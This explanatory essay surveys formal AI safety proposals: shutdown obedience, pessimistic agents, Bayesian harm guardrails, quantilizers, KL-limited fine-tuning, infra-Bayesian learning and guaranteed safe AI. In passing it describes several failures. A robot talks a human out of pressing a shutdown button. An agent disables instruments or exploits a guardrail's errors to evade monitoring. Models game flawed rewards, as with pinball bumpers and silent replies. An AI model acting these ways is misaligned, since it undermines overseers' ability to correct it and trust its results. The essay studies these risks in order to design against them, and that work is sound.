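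Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by ranking the robot's options first by whether they comply with the human's instruction, and using the value of the task only to break ties. A dictionary similarly uses the second letter only to order words with the same first letter. Such utilities are called *non-Archimedean* because no amount of the lower value can add up to the higher one. The value of shutting down also depends on the instruction, so the robot gains no utility from shutting down if the human wants it to continue.

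This would help with the harm the robot did not consider. A robot that was wrongly certain its action was worth +10 would still stop when told to, because its estimate of U could not outweigh the command. But it would have no reason to ask first, so the human would have to notice the danger herself. The robot would also have to recognise her command and know what counts as obeying it, and Benavoli and colleagues admit that this kind of preference is hard to learn from data.

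Giving obedience strict priority over usefulness can make a robot useless when compliance is uncertain. Suppose one plan does the whole job and has a 99.9999% chance of complying with the human's instructions, while another does nothing useful and has a 99.99991% chance. A robot that ranked plans first by their chance of compliance would choose the useless one. Designers could tell it to ignore such small differences, but it could then trade some obedience for usefulness again.

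Benavoli and colleagues say their approach meets all the requirements of the shutdown problem, but whether it does depends on what counts as evading a command. Obeying an instruction to stop and obeying one to continue both count as full compliance, so the value of the task determines which instruction is better for the robot. The robot would therefore gain by talking the human out of pressing the button, unless the designers had also classed persuasion as evasion. They would have to class every other way of influencing her as evasion too, including any they had not thought of.

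## Can a cautious machine avoid harms it has not modelled?

Some researchers have tried to make machines cautious about anything unfamiliar, instead of listing every kind of evasion in advance. A machine might plan for the worst of several plausible worlds, submit its plans to a second program that estimates the chance of harm, or choose only among actions people already take. These designs come with theorems, each of which depends on an assumption that designers cannot fully check.

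### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that will probably not cause certain kinds of event for the first time, even if nobody has described them to it. The agent has a list of *world models*, which are mathematical descriptions of how its actions affect its surroundings and its reward. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses a plan in three steps:

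- It takes the most probable world models, in order, until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability, such as 95%.
- For every possible plan, it finds the lowest expected future reward that any of these models predicts.
- It picks the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.

This is the worst-case rule, restricted to credible hypotheses. An agent that followed only this rule would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If copying the mentor in that world would earn more than the agent's own worst-case figure plus a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prefer this to having the mentor watch for danger,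 because people who would never cause a disaster by accident may not recognise a series of actions that leads to one.

They prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the chance of its asking for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. If w is the prior probability of the true world model, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

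1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where c is a constant that depends on E. The proof relies on a double of the true world model. The double makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. No evidence can separate the two models before E happens, so the double always keeps the same fraction, c, of the true model's probability. If β is high enough to include the double, any plan that would cause E has a worst case of zero, and the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

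The agent's list contains every world model up to some level of computational complexity, so it includes a double for every event simple enough to detect within that limit, without anyone having to write the doubles down.

However, the designers must choose β. Suppose the true model has a prior of 1% and its double is a thousandth as probable. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, β would have to be 99.99999%. The designers do not know this ratio, c, for an event that nobody has described. If a model's prior halves with each extra bit in its program, and describing the event takes 30 bits, c is about one in a billion. The designers can make the agent more cautious, but they cannot calculate how cautious it must be to avoid a harm they have not thought of.

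The theorem also does not cover events that the mentor causes or events that have happened before. After one small data leak, for example, leaks in general no longer count as new, although a leak larger than any before it still would.

A series of ordinary actions can also add up to something the mentor would not have done. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to pick heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer could eventually tell its choices from the mentor's, though in this example the difference is an improvement.

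The argument assumes that the true world model is on the list. If it is missing, its doubles may be missing too. Cohen and Hutter could make this assumption almost harmless by listing practically every world model a computer could run, but then nobody could carry out the calculation. They say the agent is practical only with a very simple list, which is much less likely to include the true model. Infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions, is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma.

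### A guardrail against dangerous actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a separate program that checks an agent's actions. Before each action, the program considers several theories of the world, calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
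|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. If B is true, this is too low. A more cautious program could take the highest figure among theories with a posterior above 5%, which gives 5%, or the highest figure of all, which gives 80%.

Bengio and colleagues prove two theorems about how to choose the cautious theory. The first applies when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The program multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the largest product. With probability one, from some point on, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. In the example the products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.008, so the program uses theory C and its limit is 80%.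 If A is true, the posteriors of B and C will shrink as data accumulate. Once they fall below about 2% and 0.12% respectively, the program will use A, and the limit will drop to 0.1%. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The second theorem does not require independence. The program ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory is kept at every moment, and so that the highest probability of harm among the kept theories is never lower than the true one.

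If the three theories have equal priors and the designers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.0167. Setting α to 0.015 keeps A and B but drops C, which gives a limit of 5%. If the designers accept only a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0033, which brings C back and raises the limit to 80%. With a million equally probable theories, even the 5% standard would require α to be below 5 in 100 million, so the program would have to keep very improbable theories.

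Both theorems require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Suppose none of the three theories is true and the action is certain to cause harm. The calculations still give 1.3%, 5% and 80%, so even the most cautious figure is too low. As in Berk's result, more independent data would only lead the program to the least wrong of its theories.

Sometimes the data cannot reveal the right theory. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the system's instruments record it. The two make the same predictions while the instruments work. If an agent disables the instruments, the data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the program probably keeps both theories until the instruments first fail. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the program can therefore block the first attempt.

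Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game where an agent chose among ten slot-machine arms up to 25 times. A payout above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so pursuing high payouts conflicted with safety. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near one, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that used the simple average.

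The game also shows how small risks accumulate. Even a guardrail that used the true payout rule allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of one. Twenty-five actions at that limit would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of causing at least one explosion. The agent's hypothesis class contained all 1,024 possible payout rules, including the true one, so the experiment measured the reward lost to caution but did not test what happens when the true rule is missing.

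Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before their method would be practical. They have not established a limit on how often the guardrail would block harmless actions. They would also need a neural network to approximate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. They suggest working with partial explanations, much like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that the method doesn't need one complete and correct theory of the world.

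### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and others, 2025) sets out a broader plan to build a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world by Bayesian inference but would not pursue goals or take actions. People could use it for research or to monitor AI agents.

A system without goals would have no reason to seek power, so the arguments about instrumental convergence would not apply to it directly. Its estimates of harm would still depend on which theories it considered. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. A filter that blocked most of them might still be useful. But if the Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, people would have little reason to use the untrusted agent.

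### Choosing among the best ordinary actions

A *quantilizer* does not need a theory of harm. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a compromise between imitating people and maximising expected value, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

The machine starts with a *base distribution*, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected value, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose people handle a task in 1,000 equally common ways. With q = 0.01, the machine chooses among the best ten, so the probability of each rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

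No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives

expected cost of quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

The theorem holds for any non-negative cost function, so it covers harms that nobody has imagined. It replaces the assumption about a true theory with the assumption that ordinary behaviour rarely causes such harms, which people can sometimes check from experience. By the rule of three, about three million ordinary actions without a catastrophe would support an upper limit of one in a million on the chance of catastrophe per action, provided that people would have noticed a catastrophe and that the new task resembles the old ones.

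If an ordinary action causes a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. Over 10,000 choices, the limit on the expected number of catastrophes rises to one, so it no longer limits the probability of a catastrophe. People making the same 10,000 choices would have about a 1% chance of causing one.

The limit weakens even faster if harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose people take each of three actions 1% of the time, independently, so they take all three about once in a million attempts. If each action is the only one in the top 1% for its step, the quantilizer will take all three every time. The designers could instead have it choose once among complete three-step plans, which would keep the combination at most 100 times as likely as it is when people act, but its plans would be worse on average.

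MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. They also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The benefits and harms might then roughly cancel out under ordinary behaviour, but the quantilizer could multiply the harms without keeping all the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the mistakes in the machine's goal. He divides true performance into an explicit part, which designers have written down, and an implicit part, which they have not. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the implicit part can only lower performance or raise it by a limited amount. If it can raise performance without limit, either imitating people or maximising the stated goal gives a better guarantee.

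Carey also compared the methods in three simple games. In video pinball, an agent that maximised the stated goal trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers outperformed the maximising agents in all three games, but clearly improved on imitation only in the game with a hopping figure. In pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers in the experiments had to learn the base distribution from limited demonstrations, whereas the theorem assumes the distribution is known.

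### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers of language models use a related method. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further to produce answers that earn a high reward. During the second stage, they limit how far it may move from the original model, usually by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that penalising a new model for diverging from the original can fail if the reward contains occasional enormous errors. Suppose the original model gives a useless answer once in 100,000 times, and the reward for this answer is mistakenly 10,000. If the new model gives the answer once in 1,000 times, its average reward rises by about 10, while the divergence is only about 0.004, so the penalty would be tiny. The other 99.9% of answers could stay the same.

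Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the original model and being no more useful. If the errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty on divergence allows usefulness to grow without limit. They found no clear sign of heavy tails in two openly available reward models, although they think the errors probably aren't independent. Their theorem therefore describes a danger for future systems more than a known fault in the ones they tested. They say developers could remove this particular danger by capping the reward.

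Another problem is that the original model only imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a new model can stay close to the original while moving arbitrarily far from the people the original imitates. Even a good imitator has not seen what those people do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take, and further training can increase that probability.

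Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It shows that an agent can wait for something unprecedented to happen and then switch to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. The agent's divergence from the imitator is limited by the lengths of a few short programs, including one that describes the unprecedented event and one that calculates the reward. This limit does not depend directly on how much data the imitator learned from or how safely the people it learned from behaved. More data make simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

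In an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, an agent played a teacher and earned a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Agents with a total divergence budget of 20 for the conversation learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Agents with a budget of 10 did this only some of the time.

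An agent that always does something the original model does with probability p has a divergence of ln(1/p), so a budget of 10 allows behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the original model to the agents with a budget of 10 about 85% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget did not make silence less frequent, because most of the divergence came from the initial switch to silence.

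Silence is a mild failure, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to test their theorem directly. But the experiment supports one important step in their argument, that training can make simple behaviour routine even when it was unlikely under the original model.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator considers several credible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them predicts. Suppose one model predicts that a driver will brake with probability 0.7 and swerve with probability 0.3, while another predicts 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.7 and swerves with probability 0.1. These add up to 0.8, which leaves a 0.2 probability that it asks for help instead.

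If one of the credible models is correct, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does. If the person would never swerve, the correct model assigns swerving zero probability, and so does the imitator. An agent with a limited divergence from the imitator then cannot swerve. The rule now excludes anything the person might never do, instead of only what the person is known never to do.

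As with the guardrail, the correct model has to be on the list. Designers also have to set the level of caution according to that model's prior probability, which they do not know. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. Training several neural networks and comparing them might help, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Young's result about disagreement between networks supports the same hesitation.

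### What caution costs

Suppose the pessimistic agent could make a valuable drug by a method no chemist has tried. The first use of the method would be unprecedented, and the theorem about the agent applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones. With β close to one, the agent would probably avoid the method unless the mentor chose it. The agent can still improve on the mentor by making better use of familiar actions, but Cohen and Hutter prove only that it eventually does as well as the mentor, and they do not say how long this takes.

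A quantilizer could choose the new method, but only rarely. If chemists would try it once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in ten million. The limit of 1/q applies to both brilliant and disastrous actions, so a smaller q allows more discoveries and more harm.

An agent that stays close to a pessimistic imitator would have to ask for help if some credible model of the chemists predicted that they would never use the method. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time, but someone has to be available in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues expect this approach to let a system perform somewhat better than a human, and accept that it may keep the system from reaching its full ability.

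The guardrail could approve the new method immediately if every credible theory gave it a low enough probability of harm. This makes it the most open of these designs to useful new ideas, but one credible theory that wrongly predicts harm is enough to block the drug. If the method is dangerous for a reason that none of the theories includes, the guardrail may approve it, whereas a quantilizer would choose it only rarely.

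## What changes when one probability is replaced by a set of probabilities?

A guardrail or a pessimistic agent gives each of its theories a single probability, even when nobody has good grounds for the number. People often choose as if they had no single probability in mind. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins a prize, and still prefer it when black wins the same prize.

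No single probability explains both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think the second urn gives red less than half the time. The second urn would then give black more than half the time, so they should choose it when black wins.

One explanation is that people have a range in mind for the second urn, such as 40% to 60%, and judge each bet by the lower end. Either bet on the second urn is then worth 40% of the prize, and either bet on the first is worth 50%. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler stated conditions under which a person chooses as if following this rule. Ellsberg's urns show only how people choose, so someone who believes in single probabilities can still call one of the two choices a mistake.

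### Credal sets

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. It is usually *convex*, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. For a single event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if an event happens, and the event's probability is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Someone using the worst-case rule values the bet at its lowest expected payoff over the set, which is 0.3, and so prefers a sure 0.4. Someone who averaged evenly over the range would value the bet at 0.55 and choose it over the sure 0.4.

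The opposite bet, which pays 1 if the event does not happen, has a lowest expected payoff of 0.2. A person who holds both bets is certain to receive 1, although the lowest expected payoffs of the two bets add up to only 0.5. The values of two bets always add up to the value of the pair under a single probability but may not under a credal set, so it matters whether an agent judges its choices one at a time or as a whole plan.

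### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel built a theory of learning on this idea, called *infra-Bayesianism*. They introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under their forum names, Diffractor and Vanessa. An agent cannot hold a complete and true description of a world that contains itself and other agents at least as complex. Kosoy told Filan (2021) in an interview that a Bayesian agent in effect gives probability one to the false claim that the world is simple enough for it to compute.

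An infra-Bayesian hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world. Suppose an agent watches a long series of bits. Every odd-numbered bit is 0, and the even-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent can compute. Before each bit, the agent can either pass or bet that the bit will be 0. A correct bet wins 1 point, and a wrong bet loses 1 point.

The hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions in which that is certain. The set includes every possible distribution over the even-numbered bits. The agent looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across the set. Bets on even-numbered bits might lose every time, so it bets only on the odd-numbered bits. Over 1,000 bits, this plan guarantees 500 points.

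The agent does not know the rule at the start. It might also consider that the odd-numbered bits are all 1, or that they alternate. It gives each hypothesis h a prior probability and values a plan as

value = sum over h of [prior of h × lowest expected reward under h]

The agent averages over its hypotheses as usual and assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves unspecified. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst, but its world models are each fully specified.

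Kosoy and Appel measure learning by regret, but they define it as the score that the best plan for the true partial hypothesis guarantees, minus the agent's actual score. If that plan guarantees 500 points and the agent collects 470 while working out the rule, its regret is 30. The agent has learned successfully if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Which kind of misspecification this removes

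Infra-Bayesianism deals with the case where every complete description on the list is false but at least one partial description is true. It does not help if every partial description is false too. For example, if an odd-numbered bit is sometimes 1 and no hypothesis on the list allows for that, the guarantee of 500 points no longer applies.

A hypothesis is useful only if it rules something out, and then it may be wrong. A designer could always add the hypothesis that anything can happen, which is never false, but in the betting game it guarantees no more than the zero points the agent gets by always passing.

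A single prior can sometimes learn a partial rule too. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal prediction method that considers every computer program and favours short ones. In the paper's example, each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The paper proves that one version of Solomonoff induction predicts the copied bits with a probability approaching one. Another version, which reserves some probability for the sequence ending, can fail to do so.

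So Kosoy's argument does not show that a Bayesian must miss the rule. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the theorem covers only prediction, while an agent must also act. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds that nobody knows whether the result still holds if the rule has random exceptions.

### How fast such an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved limits on regret for agents of this kind. The environment may do anything that the true hypothesis permits, and may react to what the agent has done before. Over T rounds, they define regret as

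T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward)

in the least favourable environment that fits the hypothesis.

The method forecasts outcomes with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor makes money if the forecasts overestimate the reward. The method sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning forever, which limits the forecasts' total error. The agent then chooses actions that either earn close to the guaranteed reward or help it tell the hypotheses apart.

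The limit on total forecasting error grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises the limit by only about 7.

In one application, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions where the hypothesis leaves the results of actions partly open. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

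H × √(S³ × A × T)

The best earlier limit was H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3). Cutting the average regret per episode tenfold required 1,000 times as many episodes under that limit, compared with 100 times as many under the new one. One of the earlier limit's two factors of H comes from a different assumption about the size of rewards. If we leave that factor out and ignore constants and logarithms, the new limit is lower only after about S⁷ × A episodes, which is 40 million with 10 states and 4 actions.

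In the second application, Z numbers describe each hypothesis. The limit now grows in proportion to Z instead of Z², so it is 100 times lower when Z is 100. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm could match the improved dependence on T in the first application.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

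Aryal and colleagues first tested the worst-case rule on two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, when the first arm pays 0.7 and the second 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can lose 0.5 per step, when the arms pay 0.3 and 0.8. But Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors concentrated on the corners of the range, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

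Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts the agent's choice before the agent makes it. One box always contains $1. The other is closed, and contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the option with the higher average payoff at every level of accuracy. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is already in them. The infra-Bayesian agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

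The third test is the closest to a safety problem. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worse case, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior.

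| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. An agent that pulls the worse arm 99 times has a regret of 39.6.

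The Bayesian agent failed only when its prior was quite far off. The reported regrets imply that the trapped arm caused a catastrophe on about 1% of pulls, an average loss of 10 points per pull. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave more points would therefore avoid the trapped arm whenever the probability of a risky world was above 4%. Every agent also included the risky world among its hypotheses from the start, so the test covers wrong priors but not dangers missing from the agent's hypotheses.

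Aryal and colleagues tested only small problems with a finite number of outcomes, where each round was separate from the next. They say their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The set is a boundary too

A credal set protects an agent only against the distributions in the set. If an event's true probability is 0.1 and the set runs from 0.3 to 0.8, the agent will prefer a bet that pays 1 if the event happens to a sure 0.2, because it believes the bet is worth at least 0.3. Appel and Kosoy's framework also fixes the possible actions and observations and assumes that the agent knows how to calculate its reward. The agent's worst-case calculation does not include any harm that the reward leaves out.

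A wider set is less likely to leave out the true probability, but it makes the agent more cautious. With a range from 0 to 1, the agent would turn down the bet for even the smallest sure payment. Narrower hypotheses can correct this. One might set an upper limit on the chance of a disaster, and once the agent has learned that the limit holds, it no longer has to plan for a higher chance.

A worst-case guarantee also allows odd behaviour when things go well. Suppose the agent in the betting game also gets a free point whenever an even-numbered bit is 1. It could skip its next sure bet after every free point and still always collect at least 500 points. Its regret would be zero because the hypothesis doesn't guarantee any free points, but it would be giving up points it could have collected. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares this to someone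 who has learned that a hot stove burns but touches it again after some unexpected good luck. A reply posted below the essay argues that the agent may need to keep exploring, since touching the stove could always have a hidden benefit. The essay concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", though better than those of the classical theory.

The same essay describes a limit that matters more for safety. Suppose an agent's first move sends it permanently to either heaven or hell, and it can't know which move leads where. No learning method can have low regret in both possible worlds. Bayesian and infra-Bayesian theories of this kind avoid the problem by assuming the agent can recover from its mistakes. In Appel and Kosoy's first application, the agent restarts from the same state in every episode, so its actions have no permanent effects.

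### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

Updating each distribution in a set separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent could be in either of two environments and has no probability for which one. The first gives a reward of 1 for naming the side showing and 0 otherwise. The second gives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, the second gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

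| Plan | First environment | Second environment | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent should prefer always saying "tails". If the coin then lands heads, saying "tails" scores 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while saying "heads" scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The worst result of either answer is 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

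Infra-Bayesianism solves this by remembering what each environment would have contributed if the coin had landed tails. If the agent would have said "tails", that is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts to the half of the value that comes from heads gives the same totals as in the table, so the agent still says "tails". In general, the agent stores two extra numbers with each distribution and values a plan as

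λ × (expected reward from here on) + b

where λ reflects how probable the distribution made the evidence so far, and b is the expected reward from branches that can no longer happen.

This keeps the agent consistent, but its choice depends partly on events that did not occur. It also requires more computation. Aryal and colleagues kept the computation manageable by storing only the corners of each set, since the lowest value always occurs at a corner. Finding the best plan for a large class of hypotheses is usually infeasible, as it is for ordinary Bayesian agents.

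### Whether beliefs should be precise

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a rational person may hold a set of probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended such sets as representations of belief in 1980, and the statistician Peter Walley developed a detailed theory of them in 1991. They argue that giving a precise number implies more knowledge than the evidence supplies. Someone who knows nothing about the second urn and someone who has counted 50 balls of each colour might both say 50%, although their evidence is very different.

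Walley interpreted the ends of the range as prices. A person whose range is 0.3 to 0.8 would pay up to 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and would sell that bet for 0.8 or more. Between those prices, they need not do either. Someone with a single probability has one price at which they would both buy and sell.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that beliefs should be precise. He imagined someone offered two bets on the same event, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. With a single probability p, the first bet has a positive expected value if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so anyone with precise beliefs will take at least one. For someone whose probabilities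 range from 0.3 to 0.8, the lowest expected value is −$5 for the first bet and −$2.50 for the second, so the worst-case rule rejects each bet when considered alone.

A defender can reply that the person should judge the two bets as one plan. Accepting both pays $5 in every case, compared with $0 for refusing both. Once the person holds the first bet, taking the second changes the worst expected result from −$5 to a certain $5, so they have no reason to abandon the plan. Infra-Bayesian agents choose whole plans this way.

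Elga anticipated such replies and objected that they can make a person's attitude to the second bet depend on what happened with the first, even when that doesn't change what the second bet pays. This is a real drawback of the approach, similar to how an infra-Bayesian agent takes closed branches into account. The reply also works only if the person knows that the second bet is coming. Someone who did not know might refuse both bets, and a defender of the approach would have to say that missing an unannounced profit is not irrational.

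Another objection is that a range from 0.3 to 0.8 replaces one arbitrary number with two. The exact ends often don't affect the decision. If the alternative is a sure 0.4, the worst-case rule rejects the bet whether the lower end is 0.3 or 0.35, and it ignores the upper end. But if the evidence doesn't determine whether the lower end is 0.39 or 0.41, the person still has to pick a number.

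## What does a proof of safety cover when the world model is incomplete?

Developers can also use sets of probabilities to prove something about an AI system before it acts. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of approaches that aim to give a system a mathematical guarantee, such as a proved limit on the probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and argued that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems. The paper points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

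Advocates of safety proofs hope for the kind of progress engineers made with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A proof can cover every input to an AI system, including those no tester would think of trying. But the guarantee is conditional and depends above all on the world model.

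### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model describes the effects of the system's actions, and a *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model would include the road, the weather, the car's other components and the people nearby. The specification might limit the chance of a collision on one trip to one in a million. The verifier would have to show that

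P(collision) ≤ 0.000001 in every world model under consideration

People could trust this result without understanding the car's neural networks. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code can check one. An untrusted AI system could therefore write the proof.

The definition also requires the world model to include all possible future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should overestimate what could happen.

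A proof of safety can be free of mistakes and still fail to cover a harm, for two reasons. The specification may not mention the harm, so a car that obeys a rule against collisions could still block an ambulance. Or the world model may leave out the cause of the harm, as an early world model for an automatic brake would have left out manhole covers.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers succeeded in building it.

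| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people cannot inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it takes human-made models seriously enough |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
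| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

At level 5, an unforeseen event cannot invalidate the proof, because the proof covers every possible world. Such a proof is possible for a rule that concerns only the program, such as "the program never outputs a word from this list". But almost any output could lead to an injury in some possible world, so proofs about harm, such as a proof that "the program's output never injures anyone", need a world model.

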